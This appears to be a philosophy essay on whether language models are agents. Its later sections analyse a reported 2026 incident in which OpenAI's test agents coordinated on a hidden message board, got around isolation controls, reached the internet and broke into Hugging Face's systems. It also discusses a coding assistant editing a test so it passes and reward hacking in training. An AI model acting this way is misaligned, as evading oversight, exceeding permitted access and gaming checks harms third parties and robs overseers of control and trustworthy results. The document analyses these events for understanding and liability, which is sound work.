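*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) attributes beliefs and goals to the character in a text instead of to the model. It compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. A hidden introduction describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. A helpful person in 2018 would have said the same, so the character seems to hold an honest but outdated belief. According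 to the paper, the model itself has no beliefs that could be honest or dishonest.

They add that the model doesn't settle on one character. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After several answers, four objects still fit, and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. The user gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates the chatbot's reply, there is a three in four chance that it names a different object. A person who had thought of an object would name the same one each time. In the same way, many characters remain possible during a conversation, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

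Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes how this could work. People wrote the training texts for their own purposes, so a model can predict a text better if it infers what its writer is like and wants. With a for a type of writer, the ideal prediction is

P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) · P(next | text, a)

Suppose the shop session so far could come from a careful developer, with a probability of 0.8, or a hasty one, with a probability of 0.2. After two failures, careful developers edit the test 5% of the time and hasty ones 40% of the time. The probability of an edit is then

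0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12

If the random draw produces an edit, the probability that the writer is hasty rises to 0.08/0.12, or two thirds. If the same two percentages apply to the next opportunity for a shortcut, the probability of taking it is 0.28 instead of 0.12. The model's own random draw has counted as evidence about the writer, as in the game with the two boxes.

Andreas surveys evidence that language models infer such aims and beliefs, and that these inferences shape their text as a speaker's intentions would. He calls this a narrow sense in which they model intentional communication. In this sense, the model represents an agent but doesn't have to be one, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone.

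The comparison with a novelist or an actor fails when the text has effects. An actor playing a murderer has her own aims, which stop her from hurting anyone on stage. Shanahan and colleagues insist that the model has no aims of its own behind the character, so nothing similar would hold it back. If the coding assistant plays a hasty developer, it actually changes the test. They say that a chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*", but concede that this distinction matters less once a model playing a role can send an email.

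They also wrote about models straight from pretraining. Later training makes one character much more stable, and the guessing game doesn't show that a model never settles on anything in advance. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet, "rabbit" was active before the second line began and affected the words leading up to it. The role-play account still helps predict how changing the text can bring out a different character, but something inside the model may still work like an intention.

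### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

David Chalmers proposes a vocabulary that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. According to the Simons Foundation's abstract for his seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the systems we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In his 2025 paper of the same title, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists think that being interpretable in this way is enough to have the belief itself. Chalmers takes no position on that, so he can say that the coding assistant quasi-wanted the test to pass without saying whether it wanted anything.

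Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to learn more about the person it is talking to, although it seems to differ from a language model in kind, not just in degree. Comparing goals with rules may answer this objection. If a user types "I am sad", ELIZA's rule might produce "Why are you sad?", so somebody who knows the rule can predict the exact reply, while somebody who knows only the supposed desire can predict only that ELIZA will ask something. Attributing the desire therefore adds nothing to what the rule already predicts, whereas nobody has a short rule that predicts what the coding assistant will do. To give this answer, Chalmers would have to include the comparison in his definition, and some thermostats and calculators would then lose their quasi-beliefs too.

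Congdon also thinks that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether models have beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) tries to narrow the gap between the two by setting a lower standard for belief. It argues that because people ordinarily attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, we have some reason to accept these attributions, provided the states don't require anything metaphysically demanding. Evidence can override this reason, and claims about consciousness need more caution. This is a stronger position than Chalmers's, and anyone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will reject it.

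### Which thing would be the agent?

If something quasi-wanted the shop's test to pass, we still need to know what it was. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main answers. The paper is about where a mind would be, but the same question applies to agents on any view that explains action by beliefs and desires.

The weights are a poor candidate for the agent, because the same weights may be used to repair a program in one session while editing a test in another, and no single set of desires predicts both. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and a single chip can process many conversations at once.

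Many philosophers therefore choose as their candidate agent the model as it runs in a single conversation, whichever machines do the calculations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it with a shopping basket on a website, which is real and keeps its contents although no single machine holds it. Goldstein and Lederman prefer conversations because an observer can predict each one fairly simply. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman expect a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any further goal in its prompt.

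Chalmers asks for something that processes the conversation, lasts throughout it and forms a single system. It should also have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. He favours what he calls a thread, which continues even if the software switches to a different model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch creates a new mind. Each model stores the results of its calculations on earlier tokens in a form that only it can use, so a new model has to read the whole text again and calculate its own. If the switch came halfway through the couplet, the new model might end it with "habit" instead of "rabbit".

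For an agent system, the answer may depend on where the plan is stored. Suppose one model decides to edit the test and the software then switches to another model. The new model can carry out the decision if it is recorded in the text or in a file of notes, but the switch destroys the decision if it exists only in the first model's activations. Chalmers's view therefore fits systems that write down their plans better than it fits a model composing a couplet.

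The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He argues that only the text and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for anything like a mind to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that later tokens also draw on stored results from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, the calculation after 100 tokens has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

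Birch can say that the stored numbers, however many there are, add no information to what he had already counted, because the text and the weights together determine them almost exactly. That is also why a second server can rebuild them. Beckmann and Butlin's better argument is that some of this information, such as the plan for "rabbit", works as memories and intentions do. Whether an intention rebuilt from a transcript is still the same intention is a question about identity, and we can't answer it from the engineering.

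### Characters as agents

The remaining candidate is the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues against Birch's view that characters are only projections in the user's mind. Beckmann and Butlin take the character seriously as a candidate because some characters have turned out to be more stable than the role-play account suggested. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers found directions in models' activations that correspond to such changes of personality, and could make a model more or less hostile by adding these directions to its activations or subtracting them.

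Beckmann and Butlin tested Qwen 3 32B in a conversation that leads the model to present itself as a conscious being. They shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier replies by about 15% towards the usual assistant, without changing the text, then asked "who are you?" ten times. Every time, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the altered one called itself a language model. This preliminary evidence, from one model and one conversation, suggests that the character depends partly on something the model carries forward from its earlier replies, and not only on a user's impression of the text.

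When a generative model changes character within a conversation, the new character has access to everything the old one said and planned. This makes it difficult to count the change as the end of one agent and the beginning of another. Similarly, people who knew the railway worker Phineas Gage said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod damaged his brain, but he was the same man with a changed personality.

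One could also count a character as a single agent across all the conversations in which a model produces it. This would explain why a user who loses a conversation and then gets the model to produce the same character again may feel that they have it back. But no memories carry over between the two conversations, and the supposed single agent could believe something in one and deny it in the other.

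The views give different totals even in a simple case. Suppose three sessions begin with model A in its usual assistant character. The first continues normally. In the second, the software switches to model B, which plays its own version of the assistant. In the third, model A becomes hostile halfway through.

| What counts as one agent | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| A model | 2 |
| A conversation, even if the model changes (Chalmers) | 3 |
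| A model running in one conversation | 4 |
| A character within one conversation with one model | 5 |
| A character across all conversations with one model | 3 |

Beckmann and Butlin regard the last three as serious candidates and don't choose between them. An explanation of an action must also include the software that carries out the model's commands. So the best candidate for what changed the shop's test is one running session together with its tools. The session contained the instruction, the failures and whatever plan there was, and the tools turned that plan into an edit. The character may explain why this session took a shortcut, just as a hasty temperament may explain what a person does without being the person.

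### Beliefs that change as a model reasons

Smolin and Wilder measured how far beliefs belong to a model and how far to a particular run of it. They had a model reason five separate times about one case, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. They then restarted the model several times from the end of each piece of reasoning, each time asking for a probability. If the beliefs belonged entirely to the model, the probabilities shouldn't depend on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

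They measured how much it mattered with

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is how much the answers vary from one piece of reasoning to another, and V_within is how much they vary after the same piece. Suppose the average answers after the five pieces typically differ from the overall average by 0.1, and individual answers typically differ from their own group's average by 0.1. Both variances are then 0.01, and the ICC is 0.5.

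The actual results were typically around 0.5, so the reasoning that a run happened to produce accounted for about half of the variation in its answers to a given case. A run's answers also predicted its own decisions better, sometimes much better, than another run's answers did. But another run's answers still had some predictive value, which suggests that runs of one model tend to share beliefs.

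This supports attributing beliefs to individual sessions when they have reached different conclusions through reasoning. We can still talk about what a model believes in general, just as we can talk about what doctors believe even when two of them disagree about a patient. If the shop's developer wants to know whether the assistant thought 5 was the right charge, she should question a copy of the session in which it made the edit, because a new session with the same instruction might reason differently.

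The test covered only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and measured beliefs but not desires. Smolin and Wilder point out that the same method could compare other candidates, such as the characters that a model plays. If a model's beliefs stayed similar across conversations with the same character but changed sharply when the character changed, this would favour counting characters, rather than conversations, as agents.

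### Whether the weaker sense is useful

The main argument for a weaker sense of "agent" is that it helps people predict what a system will do, for example that it will look for another route when somebody locks a test file. The weaker sense also marks practical differences that the term "text predictor" hides. A pretrained model that writes "now delete the old files" has only produced a sentence, but an agent system that writes the same words in the right format may delete the files.

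Critics answer that a sense weak enough to include the coding assistant will also include thermostats. Some proposals, such as Floridi and Sanders's starting definition, do include them, but the others can exclude them by requiring that a goal predict the system's behaviour better than any simple rule does, and that several of Chai and Railton's capacities work together. A thermostat fails both tests. The agent system does well on the capacities test and probably passes the prediction test. A pretrained model completing a text does badly on the capacities test, and it is clearer to say, as Andreas does, that it models agents.

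A more serious worry is that people start with the weak sense and end with the strong one. The mistake can take the form of an argument:

1. The coding assistant is an agent.
2. Agents act for reasons.
3. The coding assistant therefore acts for reasons.

The first statement is true in the weak sense and the second in the strong sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Few people would state the argument this explicitly, but the same shift happens gradually when a writer says that an agent "decided" to edit a test, then that it "wanted" to cheat, then that it "betrayed" the developer. A prefix such as "quasi" helps only while people remember to use it. Wong (2025) finds that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems are agents that can act, without asking whether or how this is possible.

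People can just as easily make the opposite mistake of treating the coding assistant as a passive tool, and leaving it alone with the test files, because it may have no intentions. The edit to the shop's test didn't depend on whether anything intended it. It is safer to name the specific capacity, such as continuing to try after a failure or changing files without approval, and to use "agent" only as shorthand for a list of such capacities.

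## What depends on which description is used?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Commentators have called the event an accident, a possible crime and a case of AI going rogue. The description they choose affects what they expect such agents to do next, whom they blame and, more speculatively, whether anyone could owe the agents anything.

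### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string known as a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods, but some programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents found ways to leave each other messages on an internal service and to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems, using login details that people had exposed online and weaknesses in the systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

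OpenAI also let three outside investigators, two from METR (an organisation that tests AI systems) and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at the company examining about 1,300 session records, most of them extremely long. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

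### Four descriptions of one event

| Description | Account of the break-in | What it predicts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | The agents wanted to pass, believed that a program would check their records for cheating, and searched Hugging Face for information about it | Agents that learned there was no such check would submit the flags they had and stop | Why training produced agents with this aim |
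| Mechanical | A shared service connected agents that were supposed to be separate and gave them a way out | With every such connection closed, the agents could not combine their work | Why the agents used the connection for an attack |
| Statistical | Training had rewarded similar shortcuts, and impossible tasks and long runs made them likelier | More break-ins in tests with impossible tasks and long runs | How the attack grew once it had begun |
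| Dynamical | Each success drew in more agents, which made further success likelier | Small early differences decide whether an attack grows or fades | Why success at Hugging Face attracted the agents at all |

The intentional description is most useful for explaining why the agents kept working when they already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to reconstruct the flags. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. METR believes that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Their false belief about the scorer therefore explains several days of unnecessary work.

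An investigator using this description would look for decisions that changed when an agent received a reason. In one case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea.

A mechanical investigation looks for the part whose removal would have stopped the attack. OpenAI had already removed one candidate. On 5 July it discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service, and over the next day it replaced the service, erased the messages and closed the routes it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages, and soon after they found another way out. Someone who thought the agents wanted to pass would have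 expected this, as with the locked test file in the shop example. But the research model had been trained while agents were using an earlier board, so a learned habit could also explain what they did.

The mechanical search could also look inside the model for anything that represented the scorer or a plan to investigate it. METR's investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

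The best evidence for the statistical description comes from which tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board.

An investigator would then ask what training had rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to set the time of a post on a test website, but the website offered no way to do this. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Proving that such rewards caused the break-in would take something like training a second copy without them. METR agreed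 to leave training out of its investigation, although The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs.

Instructions also matter, as they did when GPT-5 cheated on impossible programming tasks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents compromised outside infrastructure less than 1% as often when they ran with the software and instructions from its commercial coding product.

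The timing of the attack fits the dynamical description. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another confirmed it and posted instructions on the board. The share of agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Early the next day many runs stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack wound down. All eleven main coordinators had stopped by then, but so had many of their followers, so the decline doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered.

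The board behaved a little like an attractor. OpenAI erased one board on 6 July, and agents had set up two more by the end of 8 July. An investigator could test the role of feedback by restarting many copies of the agents from the same point in a sealed environment and hiding the board from half of them. If the agents that couldn't see the board also tried to enter Hugging Face, the spread of messages would explain less than the timing suggests.

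### What did the agents want?

METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions. This intentional description differs from OpenAI's account, in which the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol read their records and labelled each agent with every motive it seemed to express. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or the records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

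The labels are weak evidence for ranking the two motives. Nearly all the agents expressed both, and an agent might want earlier records because they could reveal how the scorer worked. METR's investigators did not have time to inspect the labels in detail. They noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The labels also depend on what the agents wrote, which may not be what produced their behaviour.

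The reconstructed flags support METR's conclusion better than the labels do. An agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it again, but it can still use information about the scorer if it expects the scorer to reject that answer. OpenAI's version can still be correct if "solutions" means worked examples of an attack that would look legitimate, since the agents did not have such examples.

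An experiment could test whether the agents were after solutions or information about the scorer. In a sealed copy of the test, researchers would tell some agents that Hugging Face's private files contain solutions but nothing about the scorer, and tell others the reverse. If METR is right, more agents in the second group should try to access the files. Explaining the scoring rules clearly might have prevented much of the attack if the agents were after information about the scorer, but not if they were after solutions.

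There is better evidence about what the agents believed they were doing. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but METR's investigators later checked samples of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often wrote that their behaviour went beyond the task. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

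Some agents also ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, and many wrote that this would help their "peers". This is some evidence of altruism, but several of these agents thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would find a flag in their records and fail them anyway. The evidence of a wish to help would be stronger if an agent gave up its chance while it still expected to pass.

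### Responsibility without intention

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under it when an autonomous AI agent breaks into a computer system. According to an article on Mondaq, the difficulty is that the law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

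Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, then a student, released the worm in 1988, and it spread through the early internet much faster than he expected. An American court upheld his conviction because he had meant the worm to enter computers without permission, even if he had not meant to damage them. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

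Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way to assign responsibility in such cases. They hold that current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention might let the people who use them escape liability. The law already deals with actors whose intentions are unknown or absent, such as corporations. It can treat them as if they intended the foreseeable results of their actions, or compare their conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI, with liability falling on the people and companies that design, train or use the program.

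They explain why this is fair even though what a human defendant actually had in mind often matters in law. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The rule protects people who might otherwise be afraid to speak. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. This argument depends on the rule's purpose, so it would still work if Dennett is right and the agents do have intentions.

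The proposal suits a civil claim against OpenAI well. The Independent Tribune reports that such claims would probably depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. According to OpenAI's own report, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission by late May. The report adds that on 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

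The benchmark's creators had seen similar behaviour. According to seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, their paper reported that GPT-5.5 had obtained 210 flags, 90 of them through weaknesses other than the intended one. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should not excuse developers merely because the path to the harm was new or obscure. By that standard, a developer could not be excused merely because nobody could have predicted this particular route to Hugging Face. This seems right, since someone who leaves a gate open can foresee that a dog may get out without knowing where it will go.

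The proposal fits criminal law less well. Just Security points out that traditional criminal law assumes a human who can be blamed for the wrongful act. If a court replaced the required intention with a standard of reasonable care, it could convict careless people of a crime that the legislature reserved for people who acted deliberately. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm to computers should be an offence. A separate offence would punish people for what they did, without anyone having to invent an intention for them or for the program.

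Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply to Ayres and Balkin that the law can sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They regard intent in law as a tool for assigning consequences, and they separate the question of whether a system is a legal person from the question of whose conduct its behaviour counts as. Courts would consider five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
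- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

Four of the factors clearly apply to the agents at OpenAI, but reliance does not, because nobody at Hugging Face trusted them. Under this test, a system's conduct might count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Gervais and Nay present their view as a rejection of the idea that AI has no intentions, but it differs little in practice from Ayres and Balkin's view. Both pairs let the law ascribe intentions to programs and hold people responsible.

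*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, describing AI agents as a new type of actor that companies should design to obey the law. By this standard, an agent's break-in is a failure even if nobody at the company intended it. But the agent can't compensate Hugging Face, so someone else still has to be liable.

Critics worry that calling these systems agents helps developers avoid blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) shows how this could happen. Saying the models were responsible may mean only that they caused the break-in, but readers may take it to mean that the company was not at fault. Gervais and Nay see a similar danger in the opposite description, because if the law gives no weight to what a system does, everyone involved can use its autonomy as an excuse.

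Calling a system an "agent" does not by itself lead to either danger. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, even though employees clearly act for reasons. Even if OpenAI's agents met List's conditions for free will, the company would still have chosen to run them, designed their isolation and restarted the tests.

### Could anyone owe the agents anything?

Some experiments on the message board were likely to end the run of the agent that carried them out. One agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then apparently decided to go ahead with the experiment. Few people would say it lost anything that matters morally, but some philosophers argue that a sufficiently capable agent could lose something even if it felt nothing.

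In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan imagines a planet of robots that have families, art and politics but no feelings or experiences. They still have goals and make plans. A scientist from Earth captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother arrives and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would be wrong to continue, and concludes that a being can matter morally because it is an agent.

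*AI Wellbeing* reaches a related conclusion from theories of what makes a life go well, one of which says that a life goes better when its owner's desires are satisfied. On this theory, if a system can have desires without consciousness, as interpretationists allow, things can go well or badly for it. The theory could also apply to very simple desires, so supporters of the argument usually require more than a goal that predicts behaviour. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) treats "robust agency" as a possible ground for moral consideration, separate from consciousness. A robust agent pursues goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and on more demanding versions can also reflect on them and revise them. The paper claims only a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon meet such a standard.

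The opposing view is that nothing matters to a being that can't feel. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argues that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does not harm it, because a stone can't suffer and so has no interests, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. Supporters of this view can say that Kagan's story misleads us, because it is hard to picture a mother begging for her child without picturing her fear. If we imagined that she felt nothing, we might see only a complicated machine protecting another one.

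This reply weakens the evidence from the story but doesn't show that feeling is necessary. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines beings that are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion, and he thinks it would be wrong to kill them for our convenience. If he is right, the ability to suffer isn't required, though some form of consciousness still might be.

The argument from agency depends on the intentional description, and it works only if that description does more than predict behaviour well. If a system's desire is only a convenient way for an observer to predict the system, nobody has an obvious reason to satisfy it. Interpretationists will answer that everyone's desires are just real patterns in behaviour. They then have to explain why a chess computer's desire to win counts for little or nothing, most naturally by appealing to how rich an agent's agency is.

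None of the four descriptions mentions feeling, so those who require feeling have to add a theory of consciousness. They mostly use the mechanical description to look for processing that would produce experience according to that theory. The statistical description helps them discount the agent's words, since people often write about reluctance before a sacrifice. Enactivists would also require a system to have something at stake.

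One side would therefore ask whether the reluctant agent's wish to continue was stable, shaped its decisions and persisted when the agent reflected on it, while the other would ask whether the agent's model has any structure that could support experience. METR's records provide a little evidence on the first question and almost none on the second.

### Do words change readers' judgments?

Experiments on wording give mixed results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Zukerman and Bender showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products and asked which they would trust. Some people read descriptions with human terms, such as verbs that presented the product as thinking or acting, and others read versions without them. Overall, the human terms did not make people more likely to trust a product. Trust seemed to depend more on the kind of product and the kind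 of human term.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, gave 2,165 participants answers from a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the model used "I", but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a voice raised accuracy ratings overall.

Only one of these wording experiments looked at responsibility. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) began with a computer-generated portrait that had sold for $432,000. They described an AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The agent wording led participants to see the system as more like a human, and to assign less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system. This supports the worry that agent language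 moves blame between people, but here the developer received more of it. Art is also a poor guide to a break-in where the developer and the user were the same company.

Proposals for better wording differ in what they try to prevent. Bender and her co-authors suggest replacing "AI" with "probabilistic automation", which avoids implying a mind. The term describes how a model produces text but leaves out tools, memory and persistence, so it would be a poor warning about the agents at OpenAI. Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology announced a stricter rule in 2022. Its staff would name the companies behind a technology and attribute agency to the people who build and use it, never to the technology. This makes responsibility clear, but a writer who followed the rule strictly would struggle to explain how the agents coordinated an attack that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

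Published accounts of the incident show why a single label cannot cover both what OpenAI did and what its agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes the models the subject of its verbs, saying they "circumvented controls", communicated and gained access. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the attack accidental. It was an accident on OpenAI's part, but the agents' steps were not accidents in the way that a slip of the hand is. A more informative sentence would describe the company's decision and the agents' behaviour separately, and leave open whether the agents intended anything: "OpenAI restarted the tests after an earlier breach, and its agents bypassed the new controls and broke into Hugging Face."
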